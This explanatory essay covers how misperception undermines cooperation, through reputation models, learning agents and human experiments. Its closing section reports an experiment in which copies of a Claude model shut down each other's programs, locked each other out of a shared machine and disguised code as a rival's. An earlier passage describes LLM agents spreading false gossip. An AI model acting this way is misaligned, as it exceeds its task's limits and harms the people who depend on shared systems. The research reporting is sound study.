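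Kawakatsu and colleagues calculate the minimum amount of gossip needed to keep cooperation stable. This minimum depends on the rule people use to judge each other, how much the recipient of help gains and the helper gives up, and how often people make mistakes in acting, judging or passing on what they heard. Biased gossip can help or hurt cooperation, depending on the direction and size of the bias.

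*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) tested gossip among programs that learn by trial and error. Each agent formed opinions from what it could see and averaged them with those of agents within a certain distance. This distance affected cooperation in both games tested. In one game, agents gather apples that stop regrowing if they pick an area bare, and sharing opinions led to higher rewards and fewer attacks. However, an agent's reputation fed directly into the reward it was trained on, so agents had a reason to protect their reputations even if nobody treated them differently. This makes the study weaker evidence about reputation among agents that care only about results. Wu and Silva also warn that gossip can lead a group to agree on a false opinion.

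### Asking what the donor believed

Ben could also have stopped the cascade by himself. When Ann refused Carl, Ben judged her by his own opinion of Carl. He would have seen that she was following the rule if he had asked what she thought of Carl. If Carl and Eve had done the same, the count would have stayed at one.

Radzvilavicius and colleagues define empathy, E, as the probability that an observer judges a donor by the donor's own opinion of the recipient. They model stern judging when everyone tries to follow the rule and both kinds of error occur 2% of the time. Their equations give 50% good opinions at E = 0, 83% at E = 0.5, and 96% at E = 1, which is about what a shared record would achieve.

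Empathy also changes which rule works best. In their simulations, stern judging produced the most cooperation when empathy was high, but image scoring did better when there was none. Image scoring is crude, but it separates people who always help from people who never do. Under image scoring, 96% of observers think well of someone who always helps and 2% think well of someone who never does. Under private stern judging with the same error rates, 50% think well of each.

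Empathy requires observers to know what the donor believed. In the model, they can look this up, and even players who never help hold ordinary opinions that others can read. A real defector could claim to think badly of everyone it refused. Empathy also may not last. Under stern judging, it can spread by imitation only if enough of the population already has it. Under simple standing, it eventually disappears, and the population ends up defecting.

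### Not giving up on someone after one bad report

The Bayesian Reciprocator of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues is slow to condemn a partner with a good record. Members of a group can be similarly slow to condemn each other if they keep numerical scores instead of labeling each other good or bad. Schmid and colleagues repeated the earlier tests of the leading eight with scores from −5 to +5. An approved act adds a point, a disapproved act subtracts one, and anyone at 0 or above counts as good. If Ann had given Carl a score of 3, her mistake would have lowered it to 2, and she would still have helped him.

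The rules L1, consistent standing and staying each kept cooperation at around 85% when used with scores, even when observers misperceived 10% of acts. Stern judging still produced no cooperation, and the other rules that let people with bad reputations redeem themselves by refusing to cooperate with each other also did poorly.

A drawback of long scales is that defectors keep a good reputation for longer. Someone who has reached +5 can refuse six people in a row before an observer stops thinking well of them. Schmid and colleagues found that scales of intermediate length worked best. But replacing two labels with a scale of −1, 0 and +1 reduced consistent standing's long-run share of the population from 89% to 46%.

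Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, reach a similar tolerance in a different way. Their players see a small random sample of a new partner's past moves in the prisoner's dilemma. In the equilibrium that supports cooperation, players cooperate if the sample contains no defections, defect only some of the time if it contains exactly one, and defect if it contains two or more. The trade magazine Lab Manager reports on later modeling by Plotkin's group that supports a similar rule, "look twice, forgive once".

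Heller and Mohlin's equilibrium requires fear (the gain from defecting against a defector) to exceed greed (the gain from defecting against a cooperator). The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 doesn't meet this condition, because greed is 2 and fear is 1. In such a game, players gain more by defecting against partners who are likely to cooperate, so they have little reason to save their defections for partners with bad records. If a few members of the population also behave in fixed ways regardless of their payoffs, the only equilibrium is for everyone else to defect.

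With the same payoffs, blame can spread when observers see only that an interaction went badly and not who was at fault. A defection gains the culprit 2, and each later defection by someone else lowers the culprit's payoff by 3. To deter the first defection, the resulting bad record must therefore lead to at least two thirds of a defection against the culprit on average. But the victim has the same record, and observers who can't tell the two apart defect against the victim just as often. Each defection then leads to at least 4/3 more, and defection spreads until it is common everywhere.

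Random forgiveness works well between two partners but does not transfer easily to groups. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* finds that the more complex rules among the leading eight are not rescued when their followers sometimes forgive at random. One likely reason is that if Ben happens to forgive Ann and Eve doesn't, Ben and Eve then disagree about her.

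### Have researchers tested this on language models?

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked language models to judge donors. The models largely agreed about how to judge someone who deals with a good recipient. They disagreed about how to treat people with bad reputations, a point on which the judging rules also differ, and the same model's verdicts also varied. Two agents built on different models could therefore see the same act correctly and still disagree about the donor. When the models' verdicts were put into a simulation of a human population, the choice of model significantly affected how much people cooperated.

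Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had language-model agents play the donation game and instructed each to pursue its own interest. No pair met twice. Without gossip, agents running on six of the eight models never helped. When recipients could gossip by posting a public message about how the donor had treated them, cooperation ranged from 60% to 100%, depending on the model.

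When Zhu and colleagues limited messages to a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told which meant good. Even when told, several models did worse than with free text. The agents coped fairly well with lies. In one test, two attackers praised each other, spread false criticism of the rest and never helped, but with most models the honest agents still earned more than the attackers.

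This is good evidence that a shared record can support cooperation among such agents, but it shows little about how a misjudgment spreads. All the agents read the same messages, and the recipient always saw correctly what the donor had done. Each agent was a donor only four times. In the stern-judging example with 1% misjudgments, two observers who started in full agreement would disagree only about 7% of the time after four rounds, so it would take a longer game to see whether private opinions diverge.

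Results from language models also don't always apply to people. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce an experiment in which people contributed more to a common pot when they could both gossip about others and exclude them than when they could only gossip. The simulated participants contributed about the same amount in both cases.

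## Does experience correct a misreading or entrench it?

Experience corrects too much trust more easily than too little, because someone who stops cooperating no longer sees how others would have responded. The translator who gave up swapping drafts after one missing file never found out that most colleagues send their half on time. If she had trusted everyone instead, unreliable partners would soon have shown her her mistake.

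In a trust game, a sender has €7.50 and can keep it or hand it to a recipient, in which case it grows to €30. The recipient then either returns half or keeps everything. Suppose this recipient would always return half, but the sender thinks the chance of that is only 40%. The sender then expects to get back 40% of €15, or €6, on average, and so keeps the €7.50. The sender sees no evidence against this belief afterwards, because the recipient never gets to choose.

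Levine and Fudenberg (1993) named this situation in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. The sender's refusal is not an equilibrium in the stricter sense, because the sender would earn €15 instead of €7.50 by changing that one choice.

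Fudenberg and Levine (2008) argue that when a false belief leads a government to try a new policy, the results show that the belief was wrong. A false belief that favors carrying on as before produces no such evidence, so players may never escape a bad self-confirming equilibrium unless they experiment enough.

The more strongly a sender distrusts a recipient, the less reason the sender has to test that distrust. Suppose a recipient either always shares or never does. A sender who puts the chance of sharing at 40% loses €1.50 on average in one trial but gains an average of €3 from each later meeting with the same recipient, so a single further meeting justifies the trial. A sender who puts the chance at 10% loses €6 on average and gains only €0.75 per later meeting, so it takes eight more meetings to break even. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (2017) mentions an earlier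 proof that even patient, rational players may experiment too little to reach the outcome they would find by reasoning backward from the last move.

Doubting one's own beliefs isn't enough to correct a misreading either. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) extends self-confirming equilibrium to players who worry that their whole model of the situation is wrong. These players still have to judge an untried action by beliefs they formed while doing something else.

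### People who learn only from those they trust

Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested this with real people in *Why So Cynical?* (2010). Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game like the one above. One group never learned what the strangers had done. A second group learned this only about the strangers they trusted, as in ordinary life, and a third learned it about everyone.

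According to *The Trust Gap*, a summary by the psychologist Jeremy Dean, 120 participants each saw 56 videos. They thought 52% of the strangers would share, but 80% did. Participants who received feedback about everyone raised their estimate to 71% and handed over their money 70% of the time. *Trust as a personal resource*, a chapter by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, reports that people in the other two groups failed to notice that their skepticism was unwarranted. The chapter also reports that the bias vanished in the full-feedback group, but 71% is still below 80%, and the original abstract mentions only a reduction.

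Missing evidence can't be the whole explanation. Someone who trusted half of the 56 strangers would have seen 28 outcomes, and even if they had chosen at random, about 22 of those strangers would have shared. That should have been enough to correct an estimate of 52%. One possible reason it wasn't is that people credited the good outcomes to their own judgment. If they thought they had picked out the honest faces, they had no reason to think better of the people they had turned down.

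People's tendency to underestimate others' trustworthiness seems fairly robust. Fetchenhauer and colleagues ran the trust game in 51 seminars for senior managers of an international bank, and every group underestimated it by at least 15%. But the games were anonymous and the players had no history together, so these results do not show how people learn about a partner who seems to have wronged them.

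### How a long conflict can end by itself

In a feud, both sides see plenty of each other's behavior, but all of it is hostile. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) shows how a feud between two groups can still end without outside help.

In their model, the groups take turns, each time through a new representative who serves only once. She sees how the other group's last representative treated her, responds in kind, and then decides how to treat that group's next representative. A peaceful act has a small chance, π, of looking hostile, but a hostile act never looks peaceful. Each group is either peaceful, meaning it wants peace if the other side does, or committed to aggression.

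Suppose both groups are peaceful, but each starts out believing there is a 10% chance that the other is aggressive, and the chance of misperceiving a peaceful act as hostile, π, is 5%. If the first representative to observe an act perceives it as hostile, Bayes' rule raises her estimate of the chance that the other group is aggressive to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69%. She therefore acts aggressively toward the next representative, who then does the same.

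Later representatives have to allow for every accident that could have started the conflict before their time. If μ₀ is the initial chance that the other group is aggressive, a representative who sees a hostile act in round t should now put that chance at

μ₀ / (μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − (1 − π)ᵗ)).

The term (1 − π)ᵗ is the probability that no peaceful act has yet looked hostile. It shrinks with each round, so a hostile act reveals less and less about the group behind it.

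| Round | Chance of seeing a hostile act if the other group is peaceful | Chance that the other group is aggressive, after seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 69% |
| 2 | 10% | 53% |
| 5 | 23% | 33% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 11 | 43% | 20% |

With the stag hunt payoffs used earlier, a peaceful act is worth the risk if the chance of a peaceful response is at least 75%. Since 5% of peaceful acts look hostile, the chance that the other group is aggressive must be below about 21%. The representative in round 11 is the first to meet this condition after seeing a hostile act, so she acts peacefully. If the other group is peaceful and sees her act correctly, the conflict ends. If the next representative sees a hostile act instead, she knows that a peaceful group would have tried for peace in round 11. That hostile act is therefore as informative as one in round 1, and a new cycle begins.

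As with tit-for-tat, lower noise makes conflicts rarer but longer. If π is 1% instead of 5%, the first attempt at peace doesn't come until round 43. Two peaceful groups still spend about 19% of rounds in conflict, down from about 26%, and this share approaches 18% as the misperception rate approaches zero. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that conflict disappears only if the initial fear of an aggressive opponent also goes to zero.

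This recovery depends on three assumptions. The payoffs must be those of a stag hunt, since in a prisoner's dilemma with the same structure every representative would defect. The groups must also start with enough trust in each other. During a conflict, the estimated chance that the other side is aggressive falls back toward its initial level but never below it, so if that level had been 25%, nobody would ever have tried for peace. Finally, representatives must know that accidents happen. Mahadew and Shock's agents knew this too, but they treated each retaliation by their partner as new evidence about its character, and their trust collapsed.

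The groups' poor memory prolongs the conflict but also helps to end it. If a group learned that the other side had misperceived one of the group's peaceful acts, it would know that everything since had been retaliation and could try for peace at once. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky point to another model in which information accumulates over time and the groups end up in either permanent peace or permanent war. In their own model, representatives who see a longer but limited stretch of the past still try for peace, though no longer at regular intervals. Even if representatives have no idea how long the conflict has lasted, each one who sees a hostile act tries for peace with a probability of about 7%, given the numbers above.

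The two economists cite Colombia as a historical parallel. Civil war between Liberals and Conservatives resumed there in 1948, and some of the most hard-line leaders helped negotiate a power-sharing agreement in 1957. The economists acknowledge that showing their mechanism explains such cases would take serious empirical work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, analyze a wider family of models in which groups can also get stuck in "traps", so a conflict between peaceful groups may not end by itself.

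### Programs that mistake exploration for a settled choice

Learning programs can settle on a bad outcome even when they all receive the same reward. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, keeps a running estimate of the reward each one brings, and increasingly chooses the one with the highest estimate. Choosing any other action is called exploration.

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied two such programs in what they called the climbing game, where both receive the number in the cell they jointly choose.

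| Climbing game | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **A plays 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The highest possible reward is 11, but neither agent knows the reward table at first, so both begin by choosing almost at random. Against a partner that chooses at random, A's three actions earn −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7 on average, and B's earn −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents therefore come to prefer action 3 and earn 5. Once B is mostly playing 3, A discovers that action 2 earns 6. B then discovers that playing 2 as well raises the reward to 7. They stay there because any change by one agent alone lowers the shared reward, by 37 points if that agent moves to action 1.

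Each agent's averages are accurate, but they come from a period when its partner was still trying things out. A rejects action 1 because B often happened to play 2 at the time, although B had no lasting preference for 2. The simplest programs have only a score for each action and no beliefs about their partners, so strictly speaking they don't misread anyone. Claus and Boutilier also tested programs that could see their partner's actions, learned the value of every cell, and formed beliefs about the partner from how often it had chosen each action. These programs did little better, because they expected the partner to keep choosing as it had before, and so two of them could know that a better cell existed and still not move to it.

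*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) connects this failure to risk dominance. In such games, learners that explore independently tend to end up at the equilibrium that is safest against an unpredictable partner, even though their interests don't conflict.

Researchers still face this problem. *QSIM* (2026) uses a version of the climbing game as a difficult test. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) cites evidence that widely used learning methods consistently converge on worse outcomes in several cooperative tasks. To study a different problem, it changes the climbing game's rewards and reduces the penalties for failed cooperation in two other tasks, so that the learners start in the right direction.

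### Optimism and its limits

One remedy is to make a learner slow to blame an action for a bad result. After each reward, an ordinary learner moves its estimate part of the way toward what it received:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate).

Suppose the agents have found the best cell, and A values action 1 at 11. B then explores, and the reward is −30. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's estimate falls from 11 to 6.9, so a single accident makes action 1 look worse than an action worth 7. A hysteretic learner uses a lower learning rate when a reward is below its estimate than when it is above. If that lower rate is 0.01, the estimate falls only to 10.59 and A keeps playing action 1.

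A distributed learner goes further and never lowers an estimate. A lenient learner ignores most low rewards early on, when its partner is probably still exploring, and counts more of them as time passes. In *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, Wei and Luke (2016) tuned each kind of learner to each game, then ran it 10,000 times. The table shows how often both agents learned to play the best cell, first with fixed rewards and then with random rewards that had the same averages.

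| Learner | Response to a low reward | Fixed rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Lowers the estimate at the usual rate | 17% | 18% |
| Distributed | Never lowers the estimate | 100% | 39% |
| Hysteretic | Lowers the estimate slowly | 100% | 26% |
| Lenient | Ignores most low rewards at first, fewer later | Over 99.9% | 90% |

When rewards are random, an optimistic learner, which never lowers its estimates, can mistake luck for a good choice. If an action earns 14 half the time and nothing otherwise, it is worth 7 on average, but the learner will value it at 14 and prefer it to an action that reliably earns 11. Lenient learners cope better because their leniency fades over time. These figures are ten years old and come from tiny games, so they are mainly useful for showing how the methods differ.

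Optimism also doesn't help agents choose between two equally good outcomes. Claus and Boutilier tested it in a game with two best outcomes, each worth 10, and a penalty of 10 if the agents aimed for different ones. Agents that always assumed their partner would go along with their plan did poorly, because each could have a different plan. When the agents also considered how likely their partner was to go along, they reached one of the best outcomes every time.

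More recent work supports optimism when both partners are optimistic. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two agents moved around a grid where the best meeting place carried a penalty of 10 if one of them strayed. Ordinary learners mostly settled for a safer, less rewarding place, while optimistic learners usually chose the best one.

An unfamiliar partner may call for the opposite attitude. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) paired differently trained agents in a cooperative cooking game. Moderately risk-averse agents earned two to three times as much as their partners, which the paper attributes to risk aversion. But this compares the two members of a pair, so it doesn't show that a cautious agent made the pair more successful. Wei and Luke also mention earlier experiments in which lenient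 learners easily found the best outcome with copies of themselves but struggled with partners that learned differently.

### When to learn slowly and when to stop exploring

Slower learning makes agents less likely to abandon a good strategy after a run of bad luck, and it also helped the agents in the previous experiments on inferring intentions. It may be enough for only some agents in a group to learn slowly. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) finds that a population of selfish learners can sustain nearly optimal cooperation if some learn quickly and others slowly. The paper suggests that this mixture might also help with coordination problems, because slow learners could keep a good strategy until fast learners that had abandoned it relearned it. But different learning speeds only preserve strategies the population starts with, so they cannot create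 reciprocity where there is none.

Agents that stop exploring too early may never find the best outcome, but those that explore for too long can lose it again. In one of Wei and Luke's runs with random rewards, both lenient learners valued the best action most highly after about 2,000 steps. They kept exploring, and one agent's experiments made the other's good choice look bad until both had switched to action 3. For that run, Wei and Luke had removed the cutoff at which their agents normally stop exploring. They had added the cutoff to avoid numerical errors, but found that it also made such losses rarer. It didn't solve the problem completely, because the two agents didn't always stop at the same time, and some stopped before they had found the best action.

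A shared timetable would remove the confusion in a game this small. B could keep to each of its three actions in turn while A tried all three of its own. With fixed rewards, nine trials would show both agents which combination earns 11. But the number of trials grows quickly with the number of agents and actions, and separately built agents would have no shared timetable unless their developers had agreed on one.

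### Anticipating what the partner will learn

All these learners treat the partner as part of their surroundings. An agent that knows its partner is learning can also consider how its own behavior will change what the partner does later. Suppose A and B are stuck at 7 in the climbing game. If A switches to action 1 and stays there, both lose 37 points a round until B learns to play 1 too, and then both gain 4 points a round. If B needs one round to adjust, recovering the loss takes about nine rounds, and if B needs five, it takes about 46. An ordinary learner in A's place never considers switching for this later gain because it expects B to keep playing 2.

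*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes one way to make such a calculation. Each learner trains with a helper program called a manipulator. The manipulator copies the learner, simulates several of its learning steps and checks how the updated copy would play. It then works backward through these steps to calculate how changing its own behavior would have affected the result. The learner only tries to increase its own reward.

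Such methods are usually weakest in their assumptions about how the partner learns. Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) note in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that earlier methods often made assumptions that contradicted each other. If two agents each assume the other is a simple learner they can steer, both are wrong. Other methods avoid this by dividing agents into fast, naive learners and slow learners that observe them, but real partners may not fit this division.

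Weis and colleagues trained sequence models, the type of program behind modern language models, with a varied set of partners. The models learned to adapt to a partner during a single interaction, without a built-in theory of how that partner learns. This adaptability made them vulnerable to extortion, in which one agent exploits the other's willingness to adjust. When both agents could extort each other, they learned to cooperate. The result depends on variety among the training partners, and presumably also on both agents being able to adapt, since an agent may give in to a partner that never adjusts.

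AI systems often get little such practice. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers typically train them on fixed data and test them on benchmarks that do not respond to what the system does. They add that developers can update an AI system within days, while people and institutions may take months or years to adjust. An agent that has learned to anticipate fast-learning partners could therefore mistake a slow response for a refusal and give up just before the partner adjusts.

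## How do people respond when a partner's intentions are unclear?

When people can't tell whether a partner defected by accident, most don't retaliate against the first defection if cooperation pays well enough. The evidence comes from experiments in which paid participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a computer reverses some of their moves at random. The experimenter sets how often moves are reversed and records both what each player chose and what the partner saw, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

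Fudenberg and colleagues ran a repeated cooperation experiment with 384 participants at Harvard. In each round, a player could give up 2 points to give their partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. In the main sessions, the computer reversed one choice in eight, and everyone knew this. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own choice, but they saw only the result of their partner's choice. After each round, a pair had a 7/8 chance of playing another, so pairings lasted about eight rounds on average. Nobody played with the same partner twice.

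With a benefit of 3, this much noise makes constant defection by both players the only equilibrium. The larger benefits also allow cooperative equilibria. The players behaved roughly as predicted. In their last four pairings, when they had some experience of the game, they cooperated in 32% of rounds with the smallest benefit and in 49% to 61% with the others.

### The first defection

Fudenberg and colleagues call a player lenient if they keep cooperating after their partner's first defection. With the earlier payoffs, forgiving a defection made sense if the chance that it was an accident was above one third. Here that chance must be above 2 divided by the benefit, because a player loses 2 points a round by trusting a determined defector and loses the benefit minus 2 by driving a well-meaning partner into mutual defection.

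The chance that a defection was an accident can be estimated from the players' opening moves. With a benefit of 8, 76% of players chose to cooperate in the first round. By Bayes' rule, a partner seen cooperating in that round had a 96% chance of having intended to. If the same partner then defected in round 2, the chance that the defection was an accident was about 76%, assuming nobody's intentions changed between rounds. The table compares such estimates with how often players were lenient.

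| Benefit to partner | Chance of accident needed for leniency to pay | Estimated chance of accident | Players who let the first defection pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 54% | 29% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| 5 | 40% | 79% | 67% |
| 8 | 25% | 76% | 66% |

Leniency rises sharply where the estimate first exceeds the requirement, but doesn't increase further as the case for leniency gets stronger. When the benefit was 8, about a third of players still retaliated immediately.

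Many participants told Fudenberg and colleagues in a questionnaire that they had taken the first defection for an error. Lenient players were not simply kinder, because when participants were later given money they could share with a stranger, those who shared more had not been more lenient.

Fudenberg and colleagues also ran sessions with less noise and with none, all with a benefit of 8. Some players were lenient even when errors were impossible, so the possibility of error can't fully explain leniency.

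| Noise level | Rounds in which players cooperated | Let the first defection pass | Resumed cooperation after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

A little noise did not measurably reduce cooperation, but doubling the noise reduced it considerably. Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised that players were somewhat more lenient at the lower noise level, possibly because their partners were also more cooperative. By the same calculation as before, a defection in round 2 had about an 87% chance of being an accident at the lower level, compared with 76% at the higher one.

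The last column shows how often players who had cooperated and then retaliated went back to cooperating in the next round. They did so less than half the time at every noise level. These players were slow to anger, as the paper's title states, but only some were "fast to forgive".

### Which rules did people follow?

Fudenberg and colleagues listed 20 rules that people might have used, drawing partly on the participants' own descriptions. They assumed that each person followed one rule with occasional lapses, and calculated which mixture of rules made the recorded choices most likely. The method recovered the mixture fairly accurately when they tested it on simulated players whose rules they knew.

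The table shows some of the results for the smallest and largest benefits. Each payoff is the average a rule would earn in one pairing against the estimated mix of players.

| Rule | Share, benefit 3 | Payoff, benefit 3 | Share, benefit 8 | Payoff, benefit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29% | 3.7 | 23% | 21.0 |
| Grim trigger | 14% | 3.0 | 4% | 24.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 19% | 2.4 | 7% | 29.0 |
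| Tit-for-two-tats | 5% | 1.5 | 20% | 29.7 |
| Retaliate twice after two defections in a row | 0% | 1.9 | 12% | 29.6 |
| Defect for good after three bad rounds in a row | 6% | 1.8 | 11% | 29.2 |

With a benefit of 8, the lenient rules earned the most, but tit-for-tat earned only about 2% less. The lenient rules beat grim trigger by much more, because grim trigger never cooperates again after a single accidental defection. Nobody seems to have used Pavlov, which would have earned only 25.4. Fudenberg and colleagues had expected people to find it odd to cooperate right after both sides had defected, as Pavlov does.

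A player could have exploited the lenient majority by defecting in the first round and playing tit-for-two-tats after that. Nobody seems to have done this, perhaps because it would have earned only 0.2% more than the best cooperative rule.

Constant defection was the most harmful habit. With a benefit of 8, 16% of participants defected in more than 85% of all their rounds. They rarely cooperated, so they had little chance to learn that it was beneficial, and meeting a partner who opened with cooperation did not make them more cooperative the next time.

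### Seeing what the partner meant

Noise destroys some of the benefits that players meant to give each other, and it leads them to misread each other's intentions. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, separated these two effects. A computer still reversed one move in eight, but players saw both the move their partner had chosen and the move the computer carried out.

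| Benefit to partner | Noise, intentions hidden | Noise, intentions visible | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 8 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

The table shows that players who could see intentions cooperated about as often as players in a game without errors. At these rates, with a benefit of 8, each player would have earned about 3.4 points a round when intentions were hidden, 4.1 when they were visible and 4.7 when there were no errors. By this estimate, a little more than half of the loss came from not knowing what the partner had meant, and the rest came from the errors themselves.

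With a benefit of 3, making intentions visible also created cooperative equilibria that don't exist when intentions are hidden, because players could punish deliberate defections and ignore accidents. Much of the frequent defection in the original game disappeared when players could read each other's intentions correctly, which suggests that a conflict of interest was not its only cause.

Rand and colleagues took the results for hidden intentions from the earlier experiment, run at least two years before, so participants were not randomly assigned to see intentions or not. This weakens the comparison, but the participants came from the same pool and the differences are large.

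When players could see a partner's intended choice and it differed from the result, they responded to the choice 82% of the time. They also used simpler rules when intentions were visible. Between 74% and 81% of the cooperative rules then looked back no further than the previous round, compared with 43% when intentions were hidden. This suggests that people track longer histories largely to work out what their partner meant.

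A minority of players still reacted to the result of a move rather than what their partner had intended. With a benefit of 3, about 15% held a defection against their partner even though they could see it was accidental, and retaliated after two bad rounds in a row. Rand and colleagues suggest that these players disliked falling behind, or feared that their partner would expect retaliation and defect first. With a benefit of 8, about 19% overlooked a deliberate defection if the computer had changed it to cooperation.

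People seem to pay less attention to intentions when they won't meet again. Rand and colleagues cite a one-round experiment in which nobody responded to intentions alone, 37% responded only to results and 47% responded to both. A single round has no future cooperation to protect, whereas a player who punishes an accident in a repeated game may lose a good partner.

How an accident is described also affects how intentional it seems. In a follow-up study with 96 people online, Rand and colleagues presented the same random process either as an error that changes a player's move or as a lottery that the player has chosen. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the bad result as less intentional when it was described as an error (2.3) than as a lottery (3.3).

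Outside the laboratory, people usually have to take a partner's word for what the partner meant. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) found in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* that most players lied about their intentions at least occasionally.

### Strict and relaxed accounting

Many favors come in degrees, so a person can be generous by returning slightly more than they received. Kollock's 1993 simulations compared strict accounting, in which each side repays exactly what it got, with relaxed accounting, which tolerates small imbalances. *Cooperative Strategies in Low Noise Environments* (1996) reports that generosity did better in these simulations than "an eye for an eye" when players sometimes misperceived each other. In *Cooperation Under Uncertainty*, Bendor, Kramer and Swistak (1996) objected that much of what was true in Kollock's study was not new. Two of them had helped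 run the noisy 1991 tournament, in which generous rules had already done well.

Van Lange and colleagues tested the idea on people. Each participant had ten coins a round and could give any number to a partner, for whom they were worth twice as much. The partner was really a program. A strict version gave back as many coins as it had just received, and a generous version gave one more. In some groups, the computer removed two coins from a gift every sixth round. These participants knew that gifts might change "every now and then", but not how often.

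Suppose the participant matches whatever the partner gave. The two missing coins are never made up if the partner is strict. With a generous partner, the participant's gifts grow by one coin every two rounds, so they return to their old level after four rounds, before the next accident.

When a computer added noise by changing gifts, participants gave less to the strict partner, but their giving to the generous partner changed little. Their average gift to the strict partner was 7.6 coins without noise and 4.6 to 5.5 with it. For the generous partner, it was 6.8 without noise and 6.3 to 6.8 with it. Noise also gave participants a worse opinion of the strict partner, even when the computer had changed only their own gifts. They knew those shortfalls were accidents, but the partner gave less in return.

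Across all conditions, the generous rule did not reduce the program's earnings. The program earned about 7.9 guilders a round with the strict rule and 8.0 with the generous one, while the participants' earnings rose from about 7.7 to 8.8.

The result is not entirely consistent across experiments. In an earlier experiment by the same group, accidents could make gifts larger as well as smaller, and participants could give at most four coins. Noise again reduced cooperation only with the strict partner, but under noise the generous partner did not get more cooperation than the strict one. *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations* (Klapwijk and Van Lange, 2009) later reported two studies with a new task in which generous partners preserved trust and cooperation better than strict ones.

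Generosity can overcome only a limited amount of noise. Van Lange and colleagues note that in Kollock's simulations, when errors affected at least half of all moves, the best of these rules was to give back slightly less than one received.

### When the two sides see different things

In the Harvard experiments, both players saw the same results, so they could disagree about intentions but not about events. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) studied perception errors. Each player saw a signal of the partner's move, and the signal was wrong 10% of the time. In one version both players saw both signals, and in another each player saw only their own signal, so a player could not know when the partner had mistaken cooperation for defection.

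This second version resembles the case in which two contrite players get stuck retaliating against each other, but people cooperated about as often as they did with perfect information. The most common cooperative rules were all lenient in both noisy versions, whereas none were lenient with perfect information. When players could not see each other's signals, they were less willing to return to cooperation after retaliating. In the 2019 published version, Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the effect of noise on joint earnings.

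The experiment supports the main finding of Fudenberg and colleagues, using a different kind of error and different payoffs. *Private Monitoring Revisited* adds that hiding the signals reduces cooperation only when cooperation is costly relative to its benefits.

### Unknown error rates, small stakes and short relationships

In most of these experiments, players knew exactly how common accidents were. If one move in eight goes astray, the player from the earlier example, who is 96% sure of a partner and then sees a defection, should put the chance of an accident at about 76%. If the player wrongly believes that only one move in a hundred goes astray, that estimate drops to about 18%, which is too low for leniency to be worthwhile even with a benefit of 8. So people who underestimate how often accidents happen may retaliate far more than the participants did.

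The stakes were also small. At 30 points to the dollar, a player who didn't retaliate after a defection risked about seven cents in the next round. In the experiment by Van Lange and colleagues, the money was hypothetical, although participants believed higher earnings would improve their chances of winning a book voucher. Neither experiment shows how people respond when a partner's apparent betrayal could lose them a job or a business.

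Fudenberg and colleagues had strangers interact for just eight rounds, too few to distinguish players who would never forgive from those who would have forgiven after several rounds. The players also could not choose their partners. Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues studied cooperation in changing social networks in *Cooperation in an Uncertain and Dynamic World* (2019), and found that uncertainty about reputations made people more forgiving toward defectors. This uncertainty also encouraged opportunism, and overall cooperation fell.

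## Do today's AI agents misread one another, and what follows?

Today's AI agents can misread one another and retaliate. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, copies of the same language model mistook each other's work for deliberate obstruction and responded with sabotage. Agents in other recent tests mostly failed for less dramatic reasons, such as acting before they had read a message, and some ran into problems because they trusted each other too much.

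### Three orders for one program

Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. They worked on separate machines, but the program ran on a fourth that all three could change. Anthropic had seen similar behavior in real use. It ran 120 four-hour episodes with each Claude model it tested.

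All the models soon assumed that the others were getting in their way on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the shared machine and disguised their own code as a rival's. Some episodes ended when one agent locked out the rest, and others ended when all but one agent gave up or all three agreed on a truce.

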